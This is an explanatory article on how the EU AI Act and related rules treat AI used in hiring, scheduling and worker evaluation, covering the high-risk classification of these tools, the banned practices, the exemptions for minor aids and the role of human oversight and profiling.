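# Human oversight of AI in hiring and worker evaluation, and when assisting a decision counts as making it

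## How AI is used in hiring and worker evaluation, and the terms the rules use

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to place job advertisements, sort applications, score interviews, allocate shifts and rate their staff. In most of these uses, the software produces a score, a list or a warning, and a recruiter or manager acts on it. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, overrule and stop such software while it is in use.

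The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation covering AI across the economy, allows employers to use these tools on condition that people oversee them. European data protection law gives special protection against decisions in which no person had a meaningful part. The United Kingdom and a number of American states have their own rules. Under any of these laws, somebody has to work out whether a tool helps a person decide or in effect makes the decision.

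### How many employers use these tools

SHRM, the American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of these, 39% had AI in their HR function, and 27% reported it in recruiting, the most common area. Among extra-large organisations, 60% had AI in HR, against 33% of small ones. SHRM also reviewed 138 possible uses and found that most real use was routine work such as extracting data from résumés, scheduling interviews and programming job advertisements. Matching candidates to jobs was among the more advanced uses. Of all respondents, 56% said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments, so they are poorly placed to know whether a tool has changed whom they hire.

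Two other surveys found far higher use. O'Bannon (2026), in *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, reported on a MyPerfectResume survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, and CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers a similar survey by Resume Genius. Both companies sell help with writing résumés, and both surveyed individual managers, some of whom may count an occasional question to a chatbot as using AI. SHRM's 27% is the safer figure for recruiting tools that an organisation has adopted. The Resume Genius survey also covers human review, which SHRM's does not. Only 6% of managers said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, while 19% said that it screens some people out under rules that humans set. These figures rely on managers' own accounts of how closely they supervise AI.

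The share of EU businesses that use AI for any purpose rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal. The share that use it for recruitment should be lower, unless firms overlook the AI in software they have bought.

### What the software puts out

The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A finer division of outputs is useful for employment, because each kind leaves a different amount of work to the person who receives it.

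| Output | Example | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The applicant holds a forklift licence | Everything, so long as the fact is right |
| Flag | Two years are missing from the work history | Whether to ask, and what to make of the answer |
| Score | 71 out of 100 for fit with the job | What counts as good enough, and what else matters |
| Ranking | 140th of 230 applicants | How far down the list to read |
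| Recommendation | Do not interview | Whether to agree |
| Action | A rejection e-mail goes out overnight | Nothing, unless somebody looks at it afterwards |

The order is only a rough guide to influence. A ranking can exclude more people than a recommendation if the recruiter never reads past the first page.

### One vacancy

Suppose a logistics company advertises for a warehouse supervisor on a job site. The advertising software takes in the job description, a budget and data about the site's users, then shows the advertisement to some of them and not to others. Nobody at the company reviews the individual showings, and the recruiter sees only a report on clicks and applications. Someone who never saw the advertisement will not appear on any later list, so later reviewers cannot correct the omission.

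The next stage is sourcing, the search for people who have not applied. A matching tool compares profiles from a database with the job and recommends names, and the recruiter chooses whom to contact. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. The draft treats one job-matching system as high-risk because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see and which vacancies jobseekers see.

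By the closing date 230 people have applied. The screening software extracts facts from their CVs (licences, years of experience), flags gaps, scores each CV against the job requirements and ranks them. The recruiter opens the top thirty. No one has read the application of the person ranked 140th, though no one has rejected her. The company may also have set a knock-out rule, such as excluding applicants without a licence. Software that only applies a rule written by a person may not be an AI system under the Act, because it infers nothing, but the applicant is rejected all the same.

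The thirty then record answers to set questions. Interview software transcribes the answers, compares the text with a list of competences, and returns a score for each competence and a short summary. The hiring manager reads the scores and can watch the recordings. If she reads only the summaries, she sees only what the software included in them.

A background check may follow. In the European Commission's example, the system uses official records, certificates, employment history, social network history, open-source material and, where the law allows, credit data. Employers receive a composite risk score, a category of low, medium or high risk, or an alert. A manager who receives a "medium" rating has to decide whether to question the candidate about it, and may have little idea what produced it.

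To make the shortlist, the company's software combines the CV and interview scores using a formula and recommends three candidates. The manager meets all three and picks one. A pay tool then suggests a salary based on pay for comparable jobs and the candidate's experience, and the manager accepts or changes it before signing the offer letter. She has met three of the 230 applicants, and software narrowed the field at every stage before that.

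### One employee

The new supervisor's work depends on similar software. A scheduling tool produces the rota from order forecasts, staff availability and past attendance. The rota is an action if it goes straight to workers' phones and a recommendation if a manager approves it first, though a manager with a few minutes to check eighty names is unlikely to change much. Contract type makes little difference to coverage. The law firm Faegre Drinker reads the draft guidelines as including freelancers and independent contractors, and gives the example of an American platform that uses AI to allocate tasks to workers in the EU.

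Monitoring systems collect data from handheld scanners, vehicles and log-ins. They report facts, such as picks per hour, and flags, such as no activity for twenty minutes. The worker's manager can ask what happened and may learn that a conveyor had jammed. If the manager lets the flag stand instead, it goes into the record without that explanation.

At the end of the year, the appraisal tool uses that record, perhaps with customer ratings and colleagues' comments, to produce a score, a rank within the team or a draft of the written review. The manager edits the draft and signs it. SHRM found that small and midsize organisations used AI more often in performance management than extra-large ones did, although extra-large organisations lead in AI use overall.

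AI can affect pay even when the last step doesn't use it. For example, a spreadsheet multiplies the appraisal score by a bonus rate, and a director approves several hundred bonuses at once. Software contributed to the score months earlier, and the director may not know that.

Employers insist that a person decides most often in dismissals. The tool may only list workers whose scores have stayed below a threshold, or rank a department's workers before redundancies. An HR officer then opens a case, hears the worker and signs the letter. In the MyPerfectResume survey that O'Bannon reported, 52% of employers used AI to support workforce planning, and only 51% were confident that it is used fairly in layoffs. Whether the hearing can change the result depends on how far the officer is willing to investigate the score and whether she can see the flags that went into it.

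### The terms

Most of the legal terms come from Article 3 of the AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 3* page. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the company that sells the screening software is the provider and the logistics company is the deployer. If the logistics company had built the ranking tool for its own use, it would be both.

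The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU where the system's output is used inside it. It also shows that the 2026 amendments did not change these definitions and that member states can still give workers stronger protection.

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act classifies recruitment tools by this purpose. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), under the Commission's draft, a restriction in the terms of use does not count if the product's marketing promotes the high-risk use.

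The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. The CV score and the appraisal score both fit this definition. Software that copies a telephone number from a CV into a form does not, because it doesn't evaluate anybody. Article 6(3) exempts some minor aids from the Act's high-risk duties, but never a system that profiles people.

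The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of the article on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. A recruiter who follows a ranking without checking it because it is usually right shows automation bias even when the ranking is correct.

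### The risk tiers and the timetable

The Act sorts AI into four levels of risk. The highest level is nine banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists them, and they include social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, meaning software that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as the face or voice. The second level is high-risk systems, which are allowed but subject to duties such as human oversight. The Commission's example from employment is software that sorts CVs. Some high-risk systems are products, or safety parts of products, that already fall under EU product law. The rest are systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and the management of workers. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the example of a chatbot, which must disclose that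 it is one. All other AI, which is most of it, is minimal risk.

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, it entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the first bans have applied since February 2025. Duties for recruitment and other Annex III uses were to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and moved the start to 2 December 2027. The reasons given in its recitals are delays with technical standards and national authorities. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. The new date is fixed, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension.

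The amending law also clarifies that if a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. An employer could therefore buy a screening tool in 2029 that carries none of these duties, if the vendor sold the first copy before that date and has not significantly changed the design since. The size of this gap will depend on which changes regulators consider significant, because vendors update their software all the time. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

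The classification guidelines are unfinished too. Legal 500 noted on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not adopted the final version, and even that version will not bind the courts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. Under the draft, as summarised in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final one. The manager's signature on the supervisor's offer letter therefore does not take the screening software off the high-risk list. It also leaves open who made the decision when a person signs one that software has shaped.

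## Why these tools are regulated as high-risk and not banned

Point 4 of Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, covers employment. Part (a) covers recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Part (b) covers AI systems that employers use to decide on workers' terms, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour. Most of the software that handled the warehouse supervisor's application and later rated her work falls under one of these parts.

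The EU set conditions on these tools, though it could have banned some of them, as it banned emotion recognition at work. The legislators gave most of their reasons in the recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law.

### Why employment is on the list

*Recital 57*, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, gives the legislators' explanation that AI systems in employment may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission adds that recruitment is the main way into the labour market. The applicant ranked 140th of 230 loses a salary and experience that would have counted in her next application. If other employers buy the same software, they may turn her down for the same reason.

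The effect continues after hiring. The Commission points out that complex, visible or well-paid assignments can help a worker get promoted, while repetitive ones can prevent it. A task-allocation tool can therefore hold back a worker's career even if nobody ever makes a decision about promotion.

Employers also have more power and more information than the people they assess. The European Commission notes that they know more about the candidate, the job's requirements and the labour market. A candidate may not know what the software looked for, and she usually can't refuse the screening without giving up the application. In recital 44, the legislators warned that emotion recognition at work may worsen an existing imbalance of power, and the Commission extends that reasoning in a footnote to the other employment uses on the list.

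The rest of *Recital 57* covers the risk that these systems will perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, for example against women, certain age groups, disabled people and people of certain ethnic origins or sexual orientations. It also covers the risk that monitoring software will undermine workers' rights to privacy and data protection.

Hiring software can repeat past discrimination. Suppose a company trains a screening tool on ten years of its own records, and in those years its managers promoted few women to supervisor. The tool learns which features of a CV went with promotion. One might be unbroken full-time work, which was more common among the men. Nobody set the tool to consider sex, and deleting that field from the data would not remove the pattern. The company then hires people the tool rates highly, and their records become training data for the next version.

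Discrimination can also begin before anyone applies. The European Commission warns that an employer who bases a job description on past recruitment patterns may repeat past bias in the qualifications it lists.

### What being on the list means

The European Commission states that classifying a system as high-risk does not prohibit its use. It accepts that supervising staff is part of any employment relationship, and that employers may legitimately want to raise productivity, protect property or keep the workplace safe. It also expects the conditions placed on high-risk systems to increase trust in AI, and so its uptake. Under its first article, the Act is likewise meant to improve the EU's internal market and promote the uptake of AI, as well as to protect fundamental rights.

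The conditions apply mostly to the provider. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, Article 9 requires providers to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must remove or reduce those risks, test the system against measures set in advance, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Under Article 10, training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Providers must also examine the data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as in the loop in the promotion example.

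A provider needs to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether its tool marks down a minority, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendments inserted, makes an exception that lets providers use it for this purpose. They must show that other data would not be enough, keep the information from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

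Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. Better data can make a ranking fairer to women, but no change to the software will give an applicant more bargaining power. The provider's duties therefore address discrimination more directly than the imbalance of power, even though that imbalance is one of the reasons these tools are listed as high-risk.

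### How uses join the list, and when human override counts

The legislators wrote the original list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The list is exhaustive, but Article 7 lets the Commission amend it by delegated act, which changes parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. A new use must fall within one of the annex's eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission must weigh eleven criteria. The amending power was not used to list employment, which was in the Act from the start, but the criteria help show what the case for listing it would look like.

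| Criterion in Article 7(2) | Applied to software that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Choosing people for paid work |
| Extent of use | Already common, especially in large organisations |
| Nature and amount of data | Whole CVs, which may reveal health, religion or union membership |
| Autonomy, and whether a person can override the output | A recruiter can read further down the list, if she has time |
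| Harm already caused, or significant concerns | Depends on complaints, audits and reports to authorities |
| Potential extent of harm | One product can rank applicants for many employers |
| Dependence on the outcome | Applicants can rarely opt out |
| Imbalance of power | Large, above all for people who urgently need work |
| Ease of correction | Low once the employer has filled the post |
| Benefits | Faster screening, and possibly fairer screening |
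| Protection in existing EU law | Equality law and data protection law already apply |

The tool's benefits and the existing protection are the criteria most likely to favour leaving it off the list. The criterion on correction is written to favour listing it, because the Act does not allow the Commission to treat harm to fundamental rights as easily reversible.

The fourth row covers human override. When the European Commission decides whether a whole class of uses belongs on the list, it must consider whether people can overrule the output, because this affects how dangerous the class is. A provider may not take this into account when classifying its own product. In its draft guidelines, the Commission takes the view that only the system's intended purpose counts at that stage, and that human involvement cannot change that purpose.

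It makes sense that a provider can't avoid high-risk status by offering human oversight. Oversight is one of the duties that the status brings, so a provider that escaped the status this way would also escape the duty to offer oversight. If an approval button were enough, vendors could simply add one. The Commission does give human involvement a minor role, as evidence that a system performs only one of the small tasks that Article 6(3) exempts.

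Article 7 also allows the Commission to take a use off the list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission cannot ban a use, because only the legislators can add to the bans in Article 5. Their 2026 amendments banned AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material, but added no ban on hiring or management tools.

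### What the Act does ban at work

The bans bind both the companies that sell a system and the employers that use it, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) notes about emotion recognition. The European Commission holds that if a system falls under both a ban and an entry on the high-risk list, the ban prevails. An employer can't make a prohibited tool lawful by adding safeguards, such as having a manager check its output.

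**Emotion recognition.** Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that analyzes the faces of customer-service staff on video calls and reports irritation to their manager is illegal, whether or not the manager acts on the report. A tool that rates the enthusiasm in a typed cover letter is probably outside the ban because it uses no biometric data, but it is still likely to be high-risk because it evaluates a candidate.

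The Act also regulates other bodily measurements according to their purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, systems that measure fatigue, muscle movement, brain waves or heart rate may be high-risk when an employer uses them to evaluate performance, but not when it uses them only for medical or safety reasons. A lorry company could use a fatigue sensor to prevent crashes without operating a high-risk employment system, but it probably would be operating one if it used the same readings in drivers' appraisals.

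**Biometric inference of personal traits.** Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act prohibits systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion or philosophy, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban covers software that guesses union membership from a worker's face, but not software that guesses it from her e-mails. The European Commission lists engagement with trade unions among the behaviours whose evaluation makes a system high-risk, and adds in a footnote that other laws determine whether such monitoring is lawful. Data protection or labour law may well forbid monitoring that Article 5 does not.

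The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that legislators banned social scoring because they considered it incompatible with fundamental rights and EU values. The ban covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and whose score leads to unfavourable treatment. To fall under the ban, the treatment must either occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

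The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret these terms broadly. Personal characteristics include performance at work and reliability. The ban covers private companies as well as governments. The score need not be the only cause of the treatment, so a system can't escape the ban by adding a human assessment if the score still plays a sufficiently important part. Rewarding some people can also count as detrimental treatment of others, because it leaves them worse off.

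The Commission treats "specific employee evaluations" as legitimate in principle, so an ordinary appraisal score is not automatically social scoring. The evaluations must be lawful and use data from a related context, and any bad consequence must be justified and proportionate. Customer ratings of a driver are not social scoring either if a platform simply averages them, though they may become part of it if AI combines them with other information about the driver.

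One of the Commission's examples of a banned system is close to recruitment. In this example, a public labour agency scores unemployed people to decide who should receive help finding work, and uses marital status, chronic illness and addiction as well as age and education. The Commission notes that Poland abandoned a similar system after it was found unconstitutional.

Background checks on applicants are harder to classify. The European Commission's 2026 draft treats as high-risk a system that can raise alerts about "controversial online activity". Its 2025 guidelines give, as an example of banned scoring, a government system that rates citizens across many areas of life, so that social media activity affects their chances of a job. The background check is narrower in scope because it serves a single hiring decision, but neither example settles how relevant the online activity has to be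 to the job. An employer that marks down a warehouse applicant for several years of political posts would have trouble showing that the posts and the job are related contexts.

### A test case: declining shifts

The European Commission classifies a shift scheduler that penalises workers for refusing shifts as high-risk, not banned. In its example, a retail or logistics company's scheduler uses punctuality, no-shows, customer and manager ratings, and how often each worker accepts shifts. It ranks workers for every slot and gives the most important shifts to those it rates highest. Workers ranked lower may get fewer shifts, lower variable pay and less predictable hours, and a worker who declines a "priority offer" drops further.

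By contrast, the law firm Faegre Drinker writes in *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) that a system assessing workers for low acceptance of shifts "could fall within the prohibition". This is probably a slip of terminology, since the paragraph is about high-risk monitoring, and the Commission's own wording is the better guide to its position. Such a rating is still worth checking against the social scoring ban because it meets several of the conditions.

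The scheduler builds its rating over months, so it meets the requirement that the evaluation cover a period of time. Reliability is a personal characteristic under the 2025 guidelines, and fewer shifts and lower pay count as unfavourable treatment. But the data come from work and are used for decisions about work, so the employer has not used them in an unrelated context. Whether the ban applies then depends on whether the penalty is justified and proportionate.

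Suppose two workers each receive forty shift offers in three months and decline four. One ranks behind her colleagues for popular Saturday shifts for the next two weeks. The other loses half his hours for six months, although his contract allows him to decline. The first penalty looks like ordinary high-risk scheduling. The second could be disproportionate, and it would be hard to justify if the employer had promised that workers were free to refuse.

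A severe consequence alone does not make a system prohibited, however. The European Commission also lists as high-risk a system that a tutoring platform uses to suspend a tutor for a month if her score stays below 4 out of 5 for three consecutive weeks, and to close her account permanently if low ratings continue. Whether the ban applies depends on how the consequence compares with the behaviour and the reason for it. The Commission says that if a market surveillance authority investigates, the provider and the deployer have to show that the practice is justified.

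Changing the data or the penalty can change the classification. If the scheduler lowered a worker's rating because she had posted photographs of a party, the employer would be using data from an unrelated context and would be much closer to the ban. If workers faced no penalty for ignoring an offer, the system might not be high-risk. Faegre Drinker's list of exempt or uncovered tools includes one that recommends delivery areas to couriers without penalising those who ignore it. Having a manager approve each rota would not help the employer avoid either classification.

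### Discrimination by software and by people

The recital is based on a prediction that AI systems may repeat past discrimination, with no estimate of how often this would happen. The real cases behind the European Commission's guidelines on banned practices come from public administration. Besides the Polish system, the Commission refers to a Dutch risk-scoring system called SyRI, which a court found unlawful in 2020, and to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In its related example, a tax authority uses low income and dual nationality to categorise suspected fraud, then stops benefits and demands repayment from families, many of whom fall deeply into debt.

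These cases are good evidence that scores can do serious harm when officials act on them, but weaker evidence about hiring. A tax authority can reclaim money from a family, whereas an employer who relies on a bad score denies someone an opportunity. That person may never find out, so complaints probably understate the harm in recruitment.

Employers also discriminated long before they had software. The word "historical" in the recital implies this, since a tool can only perpetuate a pattern that people created. The European Commission cites two judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer's discriminatory statements about prospective employees were unlawful even though no formal recruitment was under way. Court cases can show that discrimination happens, but not how common it is.

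Researchers can measure hiring discrimination with matched applications, which are pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or some other sign of sex or ethnic origin. They send the pairs to employers and count the replies. Auditors can test screening software the same way, by changing the name and comparing the scores. Software is easier to test because an auditor can run the same CV through it thousands of times, while a recruiter would notice the repetition.

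Auditing only the software isn't enough to decide whether to ban it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of applications, each with one man and one woman, recruiters working alone reply to 110 men and 100 women, while software working alone shortlists 105 men and 100 women. The software discriminates, but its gap is half the size of the recruiters', so a ban would leave women worse off if employers went back to working by hand.

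In practice, software usually makes the shortlist and a recruiter chooses from it. If their biases are independent, the effects multiply. Women pass the software at about 95% of the men's rate and the recruiter at about 91%, so they get through both at about 87%. A human reviewer reduces discrimination only if she notices and corrects the software's mistakes, and she increases it if she adds her own preferences to a biased shortlist.

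Averages also don't show the effect of scale. Recruiters differ in their prejudices, so an applicant rejected by one may succeed with another. If most employers in a sector bought the same tool, the same people could be rejected every time, even if the average gap were smaller than before. This is a good reason to treat a widely sold product more strictly than a single recruiter, and Article 7(2) reflects it by including the number of people a system could harm among its criteria.

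AI may also help detect bias in hiring. The European Commission gives the example of a system that searches anonymised records of past hiring for signs of bias or inconsistency by human recruiters. The system takes no part in current decisions, and the Commission exempts it from the high-risk duties. Employers worried about their own record could use such a tool without letting software select any candidates.

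### The argument for a wider ban

Some critics consider the high-risk category too weak. The University of Essex's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work* calls it progressive, but argues that neither isolated categories like this one nor reliance on labour law fully protects workers.

The Act's reasoning for banning emotion recognition at work could also support banning other employment uses. The legislators were concerned about emotion recognition partly because workers are in a weak position towards their employers, and the Commission accepts that this is true of every employment use on the high-risk list. A worker who can't refuse to have her face analysed can't refuse to have her output ranked either, so it isn't obvious why the law should ban only the first. Duties on software vendors do little about this weakness, since Article 9 leaves out risks that design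 can't reduce.

An employer with 230 applications and one vacancy has to select somehow. Without a ranking tool, a recruiter may skim the pile for an afternoon or read only the first thirty CVs to arrive, and the applicants have no more power than they would with the tool. An employer has no comparable need to know whether a worker is irritated. Checking whether a CV shows the required licence is also much easier than checking whether a face shows a particular emotion.

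This reply is convincing for screening but much less so for continuous monitoring. Employers must choose between applicants, but many businesses manage without recording every pause in a warehouse. The case for a ban is strongest where the software imposes penalties that nobody seriously reviews. The European Commission describes a ride-hailing platform that adjusts drivers' pay in real time, where human oversight exists formally but appeals rarely change anything. The Commission classifies this system as high-risk, so a platform could keep using it if it met the conditions, including effective oversight.

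Member states can protect workers more than the Act does, and Article 2(11) lets them encourage collective agreements that do the same. A union could negotiate a ban on rating workers by the shifts they refuse at a single company. Some laws already prohibit automated dismissal.

### The argument that the duties are too heavy

Employers and vendors can object that the high-risk list is too broad. Faegre Drinker expects most businesses operating in or selling into the EU to have at least some HR tools on it, including ones that may seem routine in the United States, such as background-check scores, targeted job advertising and shift scheduling. Job advertising can be high-risk even without profiling if it meaningfully affects who gets access to vacancies. A small vendor has to document and test its product much as a large one does, but has fewer customers to share the cost. If the expense drives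 useful products off the market, employers may rely instead on recruiters who discriminate more than the tools did.

EU institutions have accepted part of this objection. The European Commission committed to a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly" implementation of the Act, and the 2026 amendments delayed the employment duties and weakened a general duty on staff training. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among the people who operate their systems. Under the amended text, as given by Osborne Clarke, they must take measures to support the development of that literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

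The list is also narrower than it first appears. The European Commission excludes everyday management decisions that do not materially change a worker's rights or obligations, such as allocating desks or scheduling lunch breaks. Tools that only arrange interviews or organise the contents of CVs are exempt, and these are among the most common uses SHRM found in its survey of American HR departments. Task allocation is outside the list if it depends only on neutral facts such as availability, location or a required licence.

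Employers can therefore avoid many of the duties on high-risk tools by choosing different inputs. A scheduler that matches forklift drivers to forklift shifts without considering how often they have declined work would not normally be high-risk. Faegre Drinker advises businesses to remove acceptance rates and ratings from scheduling tools where they can, and to add reviews and bias testing where they can't. If employers follow this advice, the duties will change how they treat workers before any regulator gets involved.

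The remaining tools judge people, and the objection about cost is weaker for them. When a ranking wrongly places a good applicant 140th, she bears most of the loss. The employer still has plenty of other applicants to choose from, so it has little reason to look for the mistake. The applicant didn't choose the software and can't switch to a better one.

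## How the EU AI Act separates minor aids from tools that shape the decision

If a vendor can show that its screening software is a minor aid, the software is not treated as high-risk, and neither the vendor nor the employer has to meet the requirements in Chapter III of the Act, including the one on human oversight. Article 6 sets out how to distinguish minor aids from tools that shape the decision, and the European Commission explained its interpretation in draft guidelines of May 2026.

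A vendor has six questions to answer:

1. Is the product an AI system? Software that only applies rules written by a person may not be.
2. Does its intended purpose fall under point 4(a) or 4(b) of Annex III? If not, it is not high-risk as an employment tool.
3. Does it profile people? If so, it is high-risk and the vendor can stop here.
4. Does it meet one of the four conditions in Article 6(3)? If it meets none, it is high-risk.
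5. Does it belong to a larger system that shapes decisions about individuals? If so, it loses the exemption.
6. If the product is still exempt, has the vendor documented its reasons and registered the product in the EU database?

### What counts as recruitment or management

The European Commission takes recruitment to start when an employer looks for candidates and end when the parties conclude a contract, and says it can include checks on people hired provisionally. Evaluating a candidate means any assessment of suitability, merit or potential. It is enough that the software "appreciably influences" the decision, for example by putting some applicants ahead of others, even if it doesn't settle who gets the job.

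Advertising falls under point 4(a) only if it concerns a real vacancy, so a campaign that presents the warehouse company as a good employer is not covered. Software that places an advertisement for the supervisor's job on a logistics news site because of the site's content is not covered either, since every visitor can see the advertisement. Software that selects individual users by their browsing and education is covered.

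Point 4(b) applies once the person is at work. The European Commission defines a decision by its effect on the worker, so failing to promote someone can be a decision even if nobody writes it down. Software makes the decision when it acts alone, and also when a manager formally decides but "significantly relies" on the output. The director who approves several hundred bonuses calculated from software ratings would probably fit this description. The Commission also reads the Act's phrase "monitor and evaluate" as covering software that does only one of the two. This is a broad reading of "and" that an employer could contest in court.

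Point 4(b) can cover the same software or not, depending on who receives the results. Suppose the warehouse company offers a voluntary course in stock control, and software marks the quizzes and suggests what to study next. If only the learner sees the results, the European Commission considers the software outside point 4(b). If the marks feed into the annual appraisal or count towards promotion, the software is covered. The Commission applies similar reasoning to a tool that compares a salesperson's results with the company average and shows the comparison only to her.

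Whether point 4(a) covers a tool also depends on who controls it. Software that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies for herself is not covered, because she starts it and the employer has no control over it. An employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to her is covered. A bad ranking could make her miss the same job in both cases, but she can stop using her own tool and can't replace the agency's.

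This depends on the purpose for which the vendor sells the product, and an employer can change that purpose. The European Commission notes in the general part of the draft that, under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. If the vendor sold the quiz software for private feedback and the warehouse company connected it to appraisals, the company could take on those duties.

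Makers of general chatbots present them as useful for almost anything. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as intended for high-risk uses if its documents describe it as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude those uses. A maker that doesn't want recruitment to count as an intended use therefore has to exclude it clearly in the instructions, contracts and sales material. If the maker does this and a recruiter still pastes 230 CVs into the chatbot and asks for the best ten, the employer has to consider whether it has become a provider.

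### Why profiling settles most cases

Article 6(3) lets vendors take minor aids off the high-risk list, but its last sentence rules out this exemption for any listed system that profiles people. The European Commission divides the GDPR definition of profiling into three elements: automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating something personal about someone. An AI system always meets the first, so a vendor only has to check the other two.

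The Commission considers that evaluation always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, but it may be if the purpose is to draw conclusions about them. Listing the applicants who are likely to turn up for night shifts is evaluation because it involves a prediction, while listing those who hold a forklift licence records a fact about each of them.

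By this test, most of the software in the warehouse example profiles people. The CV score, the competence scores from the interview, the background risk category, the appraisal rating and the shift ranking are all evaluations of a person based on personal data. The systems that produce them are high-risk even if the manager only glances at the results or ignores them.

The Commission's examples make it harder to see that profiling alone rules out the exemption. It describes nine high-risk recruitment tools but gives profiling as the reason the vendor cannot claim the exemption for only one, the background check. For the other eight it relies on the task or on the tool's influence over the outcome, yet most of them evaluate people as well. One scores applicants' answers in an online assessment and ranks them for interview, and the Commission denies it the exemption mainly because it will materially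 influence the decision. Even if the vendor proved that recruiters never open the ranking, the tool would still be high-risk because it profiles applicants.

Whether a tool has material influence therefore matters in fewer cases than its prominence in the draft suggests. These are mostly cases involving tools that fall under point 4 but don't evaluate anybody, such as software that writes job descriptions, organises CVs or books interviews. A tool that suggests a salary from the job title, location and market data may belong here too. It doesn't profile the candidate, because it uses no information about her, but it does propose one of the main terms of her contract.

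Profiling people other than the applicants can also make a tool high-risk. In another of the European Commission's examples, software looks for recruitment decisions that depart from company policy and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews. Checking past decisions for consistency could qualify for an exemption, but this tool loses it because it profiles the recruiters. An employer that wants to find out which of its recruiters are biased is therefore likely to need a high-risk system, but it probably doesn't need one to search anonymised records for bias in general.

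### Where human involvement counts

Human involvement cannot take a ranking tool off the Act's list of high-risk systems. The European Commission accepts such involvement only as evidence that the software's task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving work a person has already finished.

In one of its examples of such evidence, managers at a consultancy decide on promotions, write their reasons and assign ratings. Software then improves the language, matches the company's style and flags wording that may be biased, and company policy requires the managers to check the result. The software is exempt because the managers reach their conclusions before it runs.

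The answer changes if the software drafts the review from a year of records and the manager then edits and signs it. She may spend just as long on the text, but she had no finished evaluation for the software to improve. The draft also assesses the worker, so the software profiles that worker.

### The four conditions

A vendor's system needs to meet only one of the conditions in Article 6(3), but the European Commission reads them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the article's opening words, which limit the exemption to systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The legislators explain in recital 53 that such a system has no impact on the substance of decision-making, and therefore none on its outcome, whether a person or a machine decides. For example, a tool that books interviews affects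 when a manager meets the candidates, but not which ones she meets.

**A narrow procedural task** changes the form or order of information without judging it. The legislators' examples are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The European Commission excludes tasks that involve value judgements. Software that files documents under fixed headings can qualify, but software that marks them "useful" or "less useful", scores them or hides some of them does not.

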